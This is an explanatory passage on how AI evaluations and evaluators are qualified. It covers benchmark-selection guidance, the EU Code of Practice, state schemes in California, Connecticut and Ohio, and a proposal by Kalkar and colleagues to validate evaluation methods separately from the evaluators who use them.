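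The International Network advises evaluators choosing a benchmark to write down what it is meant to measure, read some of the questions, and decide whether it measures the ability directly or only something related. They should also check that it is neither too easy nor too hard for the models in question. This resembles a small qualification study, but every evaluator has to repeat it. The guidance doesn't cover how to build an evaluation, how to interpret the results, or tests of how a model tends to behave, so it omits much of what a qualifying body would have to judge.

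The EU goes a little further. Its Code of Practice, as the International Network notes, requires providers to show that their model evaluations are valid and reproducible. This requirement applies to the evaluations in a provider's own risk assessment and doesn't produce a list of tests that others may rely on.

US states have started by qualifying the evaluators. California's SB 813, which passed in September 2026, lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate outside bodies that assess AI systems as "independent verification organisations". Organisations that want the status must obtain it by 2028. Applicants have to show "expertise, independence, and documented methods", but an organisation can thoroughly document a method that doesn't work.

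Connecticut has set up a pilot with up to five such organisations. A company that passes their assessment can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits, which gives it a financial reason to prefer an easy test. A bill in Ohio would let the state revoke an organisation's licence if its methods become obsolete. This is close to an expiry date for evaluations, but it applies to the organisation rather than to a particular test.

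Kalkar and colleagues argue that regulators have to check methods separately from the people who use them. An expert can follow a procedure perfectly and still reach a false conclusion if the procedure can't support the claim. Forensic science has faced this problem, and its reviewers now examine the evidence for whole methods as well as the skill of the analysts. Similarly, the US nuclear regulator's guidance calls for comparing computer models of reactor accidents with experimental data.

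Kalkar and colleagues propose that research institutes or measurement bodies such as NIST run the validation studies, and that a standards organisation set minimum requirements. The body that designates evaluators would check whether their methods suit the questions they want to answer. It would approve them only for particular kinds of work, so an organisation approved to assess AI tutors would need separate approval to assess hacking ability. Evaluators would also have to disclose when no validated method exists for a question. The designating body would at first judge organisations on their expertise and procedures, then require validated methods as they become available.
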